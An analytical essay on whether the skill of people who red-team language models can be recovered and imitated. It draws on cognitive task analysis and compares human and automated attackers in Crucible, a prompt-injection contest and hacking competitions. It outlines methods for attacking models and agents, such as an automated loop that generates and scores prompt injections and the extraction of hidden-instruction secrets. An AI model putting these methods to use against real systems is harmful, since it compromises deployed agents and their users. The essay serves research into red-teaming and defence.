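Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions worked. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but predicting the price of individual shares does not, because any public information that could predict the price would already have affected it. In either case, how confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

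Red-teaming a language model offers plenty of practice, since each query gets an answer within seconds. Randomness in the answers doesn't rule out skill. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good players can learn which bets are favourable, even though they lose some of them. But learning also requires clear feedback, which red-teamers only sometimes get. A flat refusal is easy to interpret, but a reply can sound harmful and contain nothing useful, and a red-teamer who counts it as a success will learn the wrong lesson.

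The bigger problem is regularity, because language models keep changing. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found that expertise develops more readily when people judge things that stay the same. Since broad strategies outlasted specific techniques in Inie and colleagues' study, intuitions about how to approach a model should remain useful for longer than intuitions about exact wording. Skill may also be uneven, or "fractionated" as Kahneman and Klein call it, so a red-teamer could judge one company's models well and a competitor's badly while feeling equally sure about both.

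Fast feedback can even strengthen a false intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

A red-teamer's sense that a target is about to give way could seem accurate only because they make more attempts when they have it. Suppose two approaches each have a 2% chance of working on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the red-teamer has a good feeling about one and tries 50 variations, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If they try the other five times, the chance is about 10%. The hunch will usually look right even though the approaches were equally good. To test such hunches, researchers would have to get red-teamers to make as many attempts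 with the approaches they had given up on as with the ones they favored.

A model that imitated this red-teamer would learn the same habit, because the training data would contain long, successful runs on the favoured approach and short, failed runs on the other. Developers could partly correct for this by recording the success rate per attempt.

Imitation can also improve on an expert's judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied each clinician's formula to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician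 may judge the same case differently on two occasions, which a formula never does.

This is encouraging for imitation learning, but Goldberg's task was unusually well suited to it. The formula used the same 11 scores as the clinician, and there were only two possible answers. The closest equivalent in red-teaming is probably the decision to continue with an approach or drop it. A model trained on many such decisions, given the full conversation, might make them more consistently than the experts did. Writing a new attack is much more open-ended, and Goldberg's result doesn't suggest that a model would do it better than the experts it imitates.

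### How far the 15 interviews can be trusted

The experts were describing events whose outcomes they already knew. Hindsight can make a lucky guess seem like recognition, and a person who has found a flaw can usually think of some past experience that resembles it. Going over a timeline several times may help with forgotten details, but it can't show whether the remembered experience caused the decision. Klein and colleagues had the same difficulty with fire commanders. They treated the commanders' accounts as indirect evidence and a rich source of hypotheses, and acknowledged that their analysis of the decision points was "largely inferential".

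The experts also chose which episode to discuss. People asked about a notable hack will mostly pick successes, which leaves out the times when experience led them to look in the wrong place. Happe and Cito warn that testers may also find flaws in the areas they pay attention to while missing plenty in areas they habitually ignore. One of their participants described an organ that "tingles if an operation looks fishy". To judge whether the tingling is useful, we would need to know how often it occurs when nothing is wrong and how many flaws it misses, which we can't learn from a collection of success stories.

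Wilson interviewed no beginners. The fourth pass asked experts where a less experienced person would have got stuck, but their answers are only opinions about beginners. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Votipka used cognitive task analysis to compare how experts and non-experts search for software vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process but differed in the variety of security experience that informed it. This supports Wilson's emphasis on experience. It also suggests that process may not be what separates experts from beginners, in which case a model could copy an expert's routine perfectly and still lack the expertise.

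Even an honest, accurate account would leave out some of what an imitator needs. Happe and Cito's participants looked through requests and responses for anything suspicious, guided by a mental picture of how the application should behave. A log would include the feature an expert decided to test, but not the 20 others the expert glanced at and dismissed. Asking testers to mark what they had considered and rejected would recover some of this, but it would interrupt their work.

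Finally, attacking software is only partly like attacking a language model. The engineer in Wilson's study knew why the code was flawed from having written similar code. Red-teamers with the alchemist mindset that Inie and colleagues described often can't explain why an attack works. Software flaws also tend to recur, because developers reuse components and repeat mistakes. A flaw usually remains until someone fixes it, whereas a language model can answer the same message differently a minute later. The comparison is closer for AI agents that browse the web or run programs, because they are partly ordinary software. To test one for prompt injection, a red-teamer has to work out which outside text it reads and what it has permission to do, and an experienced hacker should already be good at both.

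## What experts do compared with what they say

Wilson's hackers described past jobs from memory, so their accounts may have been incomplete as well as mistaken. Two small studies of surgeons give an idea of how much experts leave out even when they try to explain everything as they work.

### Surgeons who left out most of their decisions

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons performing a colonoscopy in front of junior doctors who only watched. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add whatever they had missed. A researcher then reviewed the films and asked the surgeons a series of probing questions. The researchers used the answers to list 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions involved,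 such as whether the bowel was clean enough and how hard it was safe to push.

They checked what each surgeon had said during the filmed lesson against these lists:

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but 16 fits the percentages better, since a quarter of 14 isn't a whole number.

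Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation. With years of practice, the steps of a skill merge and no longer need conscious attention, so the expert can't list them. A simpler explanation is that the surgeons deliberately left things out to avoid overwhelming beginners. The second description, from memory, should have avoided this problem, but the published percentages come only from the lesson.

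*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study from the same university, helps to distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers filmed three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They interviewed these experts, and interviewed three more surgeons to help produce a reference list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the background knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

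The experts covered about 18 of the 46 items while teaching. In the interview, where they had no students to overwhelm, they covered 20 before any prompting. That small difference suggests that they left out few items deliberately to simplify their teaching. With prompting, they covered 31, or 66%, so each expert still missed about a third of the list.

These figures are rough, because each study scored three surgeons and the cricothyrotomy list contained only five decisions. Sullivan and colleagues built their lists from interviews with the same surgeons they scored, and a single analyst did the interviews. A surgeon could lose marks for leaving out a step that a colleague considers essential but they do not.

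The percentages could also understate how much the surgeons left out. The lists contain only what surgeons could say with help, so any knowledge they could never put into words doesn't count as an omission. In Collins's terms, the percentages mostly measure relational tacit knowledge.

In both studies, the experts left out a larger share of the decisions than of the actions. A log records a red-teamer's messages but gives much less evidence of a decision to drop one approach and try another. If red-teamers resemble surgeons, they will also say least about these decisions when they describe their work.

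### Can people report their own thinking?

Experts' false explanations are a bigger problem than their omissions, because an interviewer can at least ask about a gap. Psychologists have argued for decades about how often people's explanations of their own behaviour are true.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to doubt what people say about themselves. In one experiment they reviewed, experimenters showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of them, while playing what they said was each person's own heartbeat. The sound was fake, and it never sped up when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they were meaningless. Yet when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of the change.

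In most of the similar experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour or bodily responses changed, but what they said about their feelings did not. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the investigators whether the people whose behaviour changed most reported the most change. Only three investigators still had the data needed to answer, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

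Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions using a theory about what would plausibly cause them, rather than a memory of how they decided. The explanation will be right when the true cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong when the cause is subtle or odd. The engineer in Wilson's study, for example, attributed recognising a flaw to having once written similar code. That explanation is very plausible and may well be true, but an outsider who knew the engineer's background could have come up with it too.

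However, the experiments differ from expert work. They mostly concerned attitudes and emotions, and the experimenters manipulated people without their knowledge, whereas someone trying to break into a system deliberately pays attention to much of the information they use.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended verbal reports. They accepted that many are wrong but attributed the errors to the questions people were asked. A person can reliably report what they are attending to at that moment, because it is in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer.

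A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says while doing a task. Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of this speech. At level 1, the person says something that is already in their mind as words. At level 2, they first have to put a thought into words, as when describing an image. At level 3, they have to do extra mental work, such as picking out every traffic hazard while driving or giving reasons for their actions. Ericsson and Simon argued that speaking changes how people think only when the instructions demand information that people would not otherwise attend to.

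They were also wary of questions like "How did you do these tasks?" Someone who has done dozens of tasks can't recall them all, so they put together a general account from the parts they remember. Specific answers are better evidence. Someone who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing. But if they immediately name the goals, and these fit the problem and the other evidence, the answer is much harder to explain unless they remember what they did.

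Both sides accept that people can't report a process they were never aware of, and that asking for reasons invites guesswork. Ericsson and Simon add that repeated processes become automatic and leave fewer steps to report, which is the explanation Sullivan and colleagues gave for the surgeons. A think-aloud record is therefore fairly good evidence of which options an expert considered, but much weaker evidence of why a particular option came to mind. Recognition, which is central to Klein's model, mostly concerns why an option comes to mind, so the record is weaker evidence of it.

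Interview studies of red-teamers have relied heavily on general questions. Ren and colleagues asked participants to describe "your typical day at work" and to explain their testing strategies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked participants what motivated them, how they categorised harms and how they evaluated results. These questions are useful for learning how organisations work, but poor for learning how someone chose a particular message. The live demonstrations that Inie and colleagues requested were better suited to that, although participants probably explain more to an interviewer than they would when thinking aloud alone.

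### Five hackers and a record of every keystroke

One study of hackers collected their descriptions of the work and a detailed record of them doing it. The study is part of ASCEND, a project led by the research institute SRI for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. ASCEND aims to defend computer systems by exploiting attackers' mental biases, so its researchers needed to know how attackers think.

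Between 13 November and 3 December 2024, Gluck, Cranford and colleagues worked with five experts in capture-the-flag competitions for *ASCEND Cognitive Task Analysis Study* (2025). Each expert spent about 4.5 hours with the researchers over two days and went through five exercises.

The first was a task diagram, in which the expert divides a capture-the-flag challenge into three to six steps. It comes from applied cognitive task analysis, a simplified set of techniques for people without training in psychology. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) presents the diagram as a way for an interviewer to become familiar with a new field. It shows the expert's overall plan, which is probably the part they could most easily have written down without an interview.

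In goal-directed task analysis, the expert breaks each step of the plan into smaller goals, names the decisions needed to reach them, and lists the information each decision requires. The interviewer asks about the raw information, what it means when put together, and how it is likely to change. For a red-teamer, these might be the text of a refusal, the judgement that the target is reacting to the wording, and a prediction about the next reply. Asking about all three could bring out cues that the expert would otherwise fail to mention.

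The researchers then drew a fuzzy cognitive map with each expert. In this diagram, an arrow between two concepts stands for the expert's belief that a change in one causes a change in the other. An expert might believe, for example, that time pressure makes people rely more on automated tools. The interviewer extends the map by asking what drives each new concept. The map records an expert's theories well, but Nisbett and Wilson thought people mistake such theories for memories of their own thinking.

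On the second day, the expert talked through a competition they had recently completed. This walkthrough resembles the critical decision method and brings out what the expert found memorable. Finally, the expert attempted two hacking challenges while thinking aloud. Participants were instructed to speak only about things they would naturally think about, which closely follows Ericsson and Simon's advice.

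The researchers wanted to compare how experts described capture-the-flag tasks with how they solved them. During the challenges, software logged each command and the system's response, along with keystrokes, mouse movements, copied text, web activity and network traffic. An expert might say they always survey a whole system before attacking any part of it, while the log shows them attacking the first thing they found. A developer who relied on the interview would build a program that follows a method the expert doesn't use.

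Logs are incomplete too, because they don't record a person's reasons. Someone who runs the same command three times may be testing an idea or may have forgotten the result. A think-aloud record can help distinguish the two, so it is useful to collect both logs and think-aloud records. Gluck and colleagues also hoped to infer a hacker's state of mind from logs alone, since a real intruder won't think aloud for the defender.

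### Little has come out of the comparison so far

Gluck and colleagues had no hypotheses to test, and their published summary mostly covers their methods. They report that fuzzy cognitive maps worked well for combining what different attackers know and believe. They also found it useful to model hackers' decisions with information foraging theory, which treats a search for information like an animal's search for food. They give no figure for how often the experts' descriptions matched their actions.

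Few other results seem to be public. The project's web page, *SRI's Adaptive Security Through Cognitive Exploitation for Defense (ASCEND)*, lists three publications. Judging by their titles, they cover a bias that defenders could exploit, the processing of physiological signals, and a way of mapping attackers' paths. Other technical reports are available on request. SRI has released the interview transcripts, worksheets and logs, but not the video recordings, so outside researchers could make the comparison themselves. The released files include ChatGPT summaries comparing the strategies in the walkthroughs with those in the earlier interviews, but these only compare one description with another.

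The study's design limits the usefulness of its data. The experts spent at most 30 minutes of their 4.5 hours hacking, and each of the ten challenges went to only one expert. The researchers also built each challenge to provoke a particular bias, such as relying too heavily on one piece of information. If an expert's log doesn't match their description, they may lack insight into their own methods, or the challenge may have provoked the bias it was built to provoke.

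The study also had no beginners. ASCEND separately ran competitions with 327 participants from 59 countries, and the logs could be useful for comparing people of different ability. But SRI mentions only two participants who explained their thinking verbally, both US Navy cyber warfare technicians, and they did so afterwards.

Researchers can avoid the problem of different challenges by giving everyone the same one. Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad did something close to this in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*. They asked experienced reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its original source code, to find a vulnerability in a small program by reading its compiled code, without running it. Votipka's comparison of experts and non-experts suggests looking for differences more in the experience people draw on than in the process they follow.

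### Whether the recovered knowledge helps anyone

Training courses are a test of whether cognitive task analysis recovers real knowledge. If experts' accounts were mostly invention, teaching those accounts to other people should do little good.

*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies, most of them randomised trials, with 327 participants in total. In the pooled trials that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with conventional teaching, surgical trainees who received the training scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on tests of what they knew about a procedure (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 standard deviations higher on technical performance (1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee who received it would have better technical performance than about 98% of those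 taught conventionally.

That effect is huge, and probably larger than we should expect elsewhere. Each pooled result for trainees came from only four small trials. Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias, partly because study protocols were unavailable. Almost all the studies tested people on simulators or models. Only one reported outcomes for real patients. It found two complications in the conventional group and none in the other, too few to show a difference.

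The two trials that measured technical performance in medical students alone found no significant advantage. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some surgical background before they can use an expert's account of the difficult decisions. A language model might likewise need some prior knowledge of security to make use of red-teamers' explanations, though a model already trained on many texts about security might be more like a surgical trainee than a medical student.

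The trainees' results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Nisbett and Wilson, because the surgeons' accounts seem to have contained something useful. But the courses also divided each operation into clear steps, and that alone could have helped the trainees, even if some of the surgeons' reasons were wrong.

A military project relied more on watching experts. *NDMA's CTA in E/Affect Stage One Report* (2023), a collection of success stories from the Naturalistic Decision Making Association, describes how researchers studied two experts at finding landmines with handheld detectors. The researchers observed the experts, analysed their behaviour, recorded them thinking aloud and built models of their skill, then designed training around those models. Soldiers found about 15% to 17% of the mines before the training and 87% after 15 hours of it, with no increase in false alarms.

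The association's members voted this the best of 14 submissions, so it isn't a typical result. The report also gives no comparison with soldiers who spent the same 15 hours practising in some other way. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from recorded behaviour, because the researchers didn't have to depend on what the two experts could explain.

### The study nobody seems to have done

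There appears to be no published cognitive task analysis of people who attack language models. The live demonstrations in Inie and colleagues' interviews come closest, but the participants had no shared task, and the researchers didn't systematically check the participants' descriptions against logs.

A lack of suitable methods isn't the reason. *Protocols for CTA*, a manual for researchers, covers topics from interview techniques to record-keeping. Such studies don't have to be tiny, either. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues used cognitive interviews in a study of 102 anaesthetists, who each worked through four simulated emergencies.

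A similar study of red-teamers could give experts and beginners the same targets and keep the model versions fixed throughout. Participants would think aloud while software logged every message and reply. Afterwards, an interviewer could go through the log with them and ask about particular decisions, including decisions to give up on an approach. Questions about a specific message would be easier to answer accurately than questions about general strategy.

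The researchers would also need to check that the cues experts mentioned separate strong red-teamers from weak ones. The NDMA report describes how another team did this for childhood sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior physicians, and built simulated cases around the cues in their stories. Experienced doctors were more likely than residents to recognise sepsis in the simulations, which suggests that the cases required at least some of the experts' skill.

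Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. At that rate, one-hour sessions with ten experts and ten beginners would take one analyst 600 to 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. An AI company could easily afford that, but outside researchers might struggle to get access.

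## How skilled people compare with automated search on the same tasks

Contest platforms have logged many people attacking the same language models. Some typed every message themselves, and others wrote programs to send messages. In one contest, researchers also ran a fully automated attacker on the same tasks.

### Crucible

The largest of these logs comes from Crucible, a free site run by the company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical challenge, the user had to extract a secret from a language model's hidden instructions or get the model to misuse a database. Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, and Dreadnode supplied sample code to get them started.

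Only 1.97% of the queries succeeded, but users who tried a challenge eventually solved it 48.8% of the time. The per-query rate is low partly because persistent users sent many queries to the hardest challenges. One challenge received 55,201 queries, about a quarter of the total, and only 14 of the 311 users who tried it succeeded. The median user sent 18 queries in all, while the most active sent 37,698.

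Mulla and colleagues then compared manual and automated work. The unit here is one user's work on one challenge:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Both by hand and with a program | 187 | 63.1% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |

The last two groups together had a success rate of 69.5%, 22 percentage points above the manual rate. The paper reports that 5.2% of users automated, but that figure matches the share of cases (347 of about 6,630) rather than of users.

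### Where the 22 points could come from

Choosing easier challenges explains almost none of the gap between the people who automated and those who worked manually. The paper gives success rates for each challenge. If the people who automated had succeeded only as often as manual users did on the same challenges, they would have solved about 48%, which is almost exactly the overall manual rate.

Differences between the users are a more likely explanation. Someone who can write a program to attack a language model probably knows more about these systems than the average visitor and is probably more determined to win, so they might also have done better by hand. To separate the effect of the program from the effect of the user, Dreadnode would have had to decide at random who could use a program.

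Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but the users who combined the two did worse than those who only automated. This may be because people often write a program after failing by hand, so the mixed group would contain more cases that had already gone badly.

Another problem is that Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs whether a person or a program was sending the messages. They divided each user's activity into sessions and labeled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any minute. They labeled sessions with 10 or fewer requests manual. They then trained a classifier partly on these labels, and its most important feature was the number of requests. Finally, they used two language models to judge the sessions the classifier flagged as possibly automated.

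Sessions were therefore classed as automated partly because of heavy use, which also makes success more likely for both people and programs. Someone who sent three messages and gave up would count as a manual failure, lowering the manual success rate. The rule sometimes raised that rate instead, because a program that succeeded within ten requests would count as a manual success. Mulla and colleagues think their method probably labelled too many manual sessions as automated.

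Programs also made more attempts per session than people did. The paper reports averages of 472.5 per automated session and 8 per manual session. The first figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole data set. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 per automated session, which is still nine times the manual average. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, that difference alone would raise the success rate per session from about 8% to 52%.

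Crucible is therefore good evidence that persistence helps, and that programs make it easier to persist. It is much weaker evidence that a program chooses its next attempt better than a person does. People also wrote the programs, so the comparison is between people who used scripts and people who didn't.

### How long the solutions took

Users who succeeded manually took a median of 1.5 minutes to reach a solution, compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual users as 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of those two medians is nearly eight.

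Neither ratio is a good measure of human intuition. Someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program, so nearly all the quick solutions end up in the manual group, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured time from a user's first message, including any breaks. Time spent writing a program beforehand would therefore not count, but a night's sleep between two manual attempts would add eight hours.

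On one challenge, solving by hand was faster by the median but slower by the mean. The median time was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with a program, while the mean was about 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with a program. The mean for solving by hand is presumably so high because a few people came back to the challenge weeks later and solved it.

Most of the targets were also weak by current standards. Many challenges used GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout, and many of the others used Mixtral, an open model from 2023, for nearly the whole period. Quick manual successes may be rarer against models with better defences.

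### The 29 shared scenarios

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. As part of the testing, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. In each scenario, the attacker had to write a prompt injection for an AI agent doing office work, such as handling messages or travel plans.

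The automated attacker was a search program that kept a pool of earlier attempts. In each round, it gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a sample of these attempts with the target's replies and a score for each. The model wrote new variations, the program tried them on the target, and another language model rated the results from 1 to 10. Later rounds could then draw on the new attempts. In effect, the program worked from a process record of its own search, while few of the hobbyists in Inie and colleagues' study had kept such a record.

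People and an automated search program attempted the same 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, so the participants as a group scored 100%. The program succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. One scored 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program.

The best individual led by only about two of the 29 scenarios, since 69% is 20 scenarios and 75% is closest to 22. Nasr and colleagues found that the program's results varied a lot from run to run, so another run could easily have closed or widened the gap.

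### Three different answers from the same crowd

Whether people beat the program depends on whether it is compared with the average person, the top scorer or the whole group. Suppose 300 equally skilled people each have an independent 1% chance of solving any given scenario. The average person would solve 1% of the 29 scenarios. The top scorer would typically solve two or three, or 7% to 10%, by luck. The group would solve about 95%, because a scenario counts as solved if any of the 300 succeeds.

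The group's score is the most useful of these for a developer who wants to know whether determined strangers will break a defence. But comparing it with the program's score is unfair, because hundreds of people tried some scenarios, each starting fresh and perhaps with a new idea, while the program had one run at each. Nasr and colleagues expect that the program would benefit significantly from several independent runs.

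The average score understates how well skilled people do. In most challenges, fewer than one submission in ten succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues point out that most attacks in an open contest may come from beginners or people sending spam. The contest also offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and deducted points for length, so people had a reason to keep submitting shorter, riskier versions after they had succeeded.

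The success rate per submission can be a poor measure of a defence's strength. Against one target, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no added defence and 23.8% succeeded when a filter protected it. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that people had learned from one before trying the other, than that the filter helped the attackers.

The best individual's score comes closest to measuring skill, but Nasr and colleagues picked the best of only three people after seeing the results. Anyone who attempts all 29 scenarios is also unusually persistent, and people put more effort into some scenarios than others. A better study would choose experts by their results on one set of tasks, then compare them with the program on a new set, giving both the same number of queries.

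Even then, the contestants and the program would need to work under the same conditions. The contestants did not know which model they were facing or whether it had a defence. To score, they had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and still let it finish the user's original task, while the program only had to make it carry out the attacker's. Nasr and colleagues dropped the extra requirement when they counted the contestants' successes, but the contestants had still written their attacks with it in mind.

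A collection of everyone's successful attacks would contain a solution to all 29 scenarios, although none of the three people who tried every scenario solved them all. A model trained to imitate the whole collection could learn a wider range of approaches than any one contributor knew, much as Inie and colleagues' participants borrowed from one another. But the finished attacks alone would not show which approach to try first against a new target, or when to drop it.

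### What can be read from a log

Timestamped logs contain some of that missing information. In Crucible, programs usually sent messages at regular intervals, whereas people worked irregularly and often paused between receiving a reply and sending their next message. Mulla and colleagues call these gaps "thinking periods". Some users explored by hand, ran a batch of automated attempts, and then paused before launching another batch. These users seem to have directed the search themselves and left the repetitive part to a program.

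The clearest sign of adaptive search is a change that responds to the target's last reply. If the target objects to one word and the next message avoids it, the attacker probably noticed the objection. Longer sequences show how many failures an attacker tolerates before changing approach, and whether they return to an approach they abandoned. A developer could use such sequences to train a model to make the same decisions.

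A pause is harder to interpret, because the user may have been studying the reply, asking a friend for help or making lunch. Mulla and colleagues start a new session after any gap of more than five minutes, so someone who thinks for six minutes and then sends the winning message appears to have solved the challenge at the start of a new session. They note that their logs may miss reflection and planning done away from the site.

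A sudden improvement in a person's log is also ambiguous evidence of insight, because an automated attacker can improve in the same way. Nasr and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and against one defence it failed almost completely at first. Midway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked and then refined them rapidly.

Logs are better at showing where people's behavior differs from what they say. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, recorded 2,299 chat messages from 38 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. Beforehand, 80% of the participants in the study had said they would work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, participants most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it.

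Most had also said they preferred to understand a command before running it. Yet users sent back the result a median of 23 seconds after the assistant suggested a command, and they rejected less than 1% of the commands it suggested. When the assistant proposed a next step without being asked, users who simply agreed did so after a median of 14 seconds. An expert might need only a glance to see that a command was sensible, but the person who had written the challenges read six of the logs and thought users were essentially passing messages between the AI and the computer.

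This reviewer also noticed that people with little expertise went down "rabbit holes" on hard challenges, where they kept refining an approach that could not work. Stronger players told the assistant what they suspected, what they had observed and which results seemed relevant. Working with an assistant is a little like thinking aloud, because the player has to type hypotheses that would otherwise stay unspoken. Such chats could be an easy way to collect process records for imitation learning, though they would leave out anything a player noticed but didn't type.

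### Human and AI teams in hacking contests

More comparisons exist for attacks on ordinary software, and some are newer. In 2025, Palisade Research entered autonomous AI agents in two capture-the-flag tournaments with thousands of participants. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, the agents beat most of their human competitors.

Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same 17 challenges as the people in their contest. The challenges were new, so the agents could not have seen the solutions during training. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours and for less than $100. It was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, each of which had up to three attempts at a challenge. The people were mostly undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 who joined the study had never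 taken part in such a contest, so second place does not mean the agent is near the level of the best professionals.

People and agents did better on different kinds of challenges. In one logic challenge, 44% of human teams succeeded, compared with about 92% of agents. In reverse engineering, human teams were ahead by about 10 percentage points. The mix of challenges can therefore decide who wins, and including more reverse engineering would have made the people look better.

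Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice and training, ran a much bigger contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. People supervised the agents, so the comparison is between people with AI and people without it.

The briefing gives two estimates of the AI teams' advantage. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, an advantage of about 1.7 times. Among all teams that attempted anything, the figure is 3.2 times. Part of the difference comes from including teams that solved nothing, which were more common on the human side. The rest arises because Hack The Box calculated the larger figure by dividing the AI teams' success rate by the human teams' rate on each challenge, then averaging these ratios.

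Hard challenges can dominate an average of success-rate ratios. Suppose AI teams solve an easy challenge 60% of the time and human teams 50%, while on a hard one the rates are 5% and 1%. The AI-to-human ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, but the AI teams' average success rate across the two challenges is only 27% higher.

The AI teams' advantage shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human teams, so the human side had many more chances to include an exceptional one.

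The speed results depend on the statistic as well. Using median solving times, Hack The Box found that AI teams were 43% faster than human teams among all teams that solved anything, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* described AI teams as slightly slower on average across all solving teams. Both can be true if a minority of AI teams took a very long time. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, which sound like the rabbit holes at the university contest.

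Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (August 2026) covers the company's 2026 competition for business security teams, where 54 teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents. These were 2.7% of all accounts and produced 4.2% of the correct solutions. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had agents, but only 33 of the top 100 did. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024, and the median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26.1 hours in 2024.

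These results don't show how much the agents helped, because strong teams may have been the first to adopt them, as with automation in Crucible. Hack The Box acknowledges this and notes that the challenges, competitors and other tools also changed over the three years. Counting agent accounts probably understates the use of AI, since players could also consult a chatbot without registering it.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported these figures in late August, but the headline result is NeuroGrid's 36 to 32 score, which was then nine months old, so readers could easily mistake it for a new human win.

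AI teams did less well in two other contests in 2026. At the July finals of Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul, an AI system came 18th in the general division. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that it was judged to still fall short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a student contest in which a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents finished seventh of 11. The agents were defending a network, so their result is weak evidence about skill at attacking one.

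### The human lead is an old result

Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones "at this moment in time". Their search program used a model that several newer generations have since surpassed, and NeuroGrid took place only a month later, so neither result is good evidence about the best automated attackers at the end of 2026.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly such results can go out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt to break into it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber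 test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The models didn't compete against people in AISI's test, so it can't show that they are better than the strongest human hackers.

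Breaking into a network is also a different task from getting a language model to misbehave. The results of GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer trained by practice, are more relevant to the second task than those of any hacking contest. Repeating the 29 scenarios with a 2026 model writing the variations would also be worthwhile. Running each scenario once would take at most 23,200 queries in total, and a few independent runs would show how much of the crowd's perfect score came from its many fresh starts.

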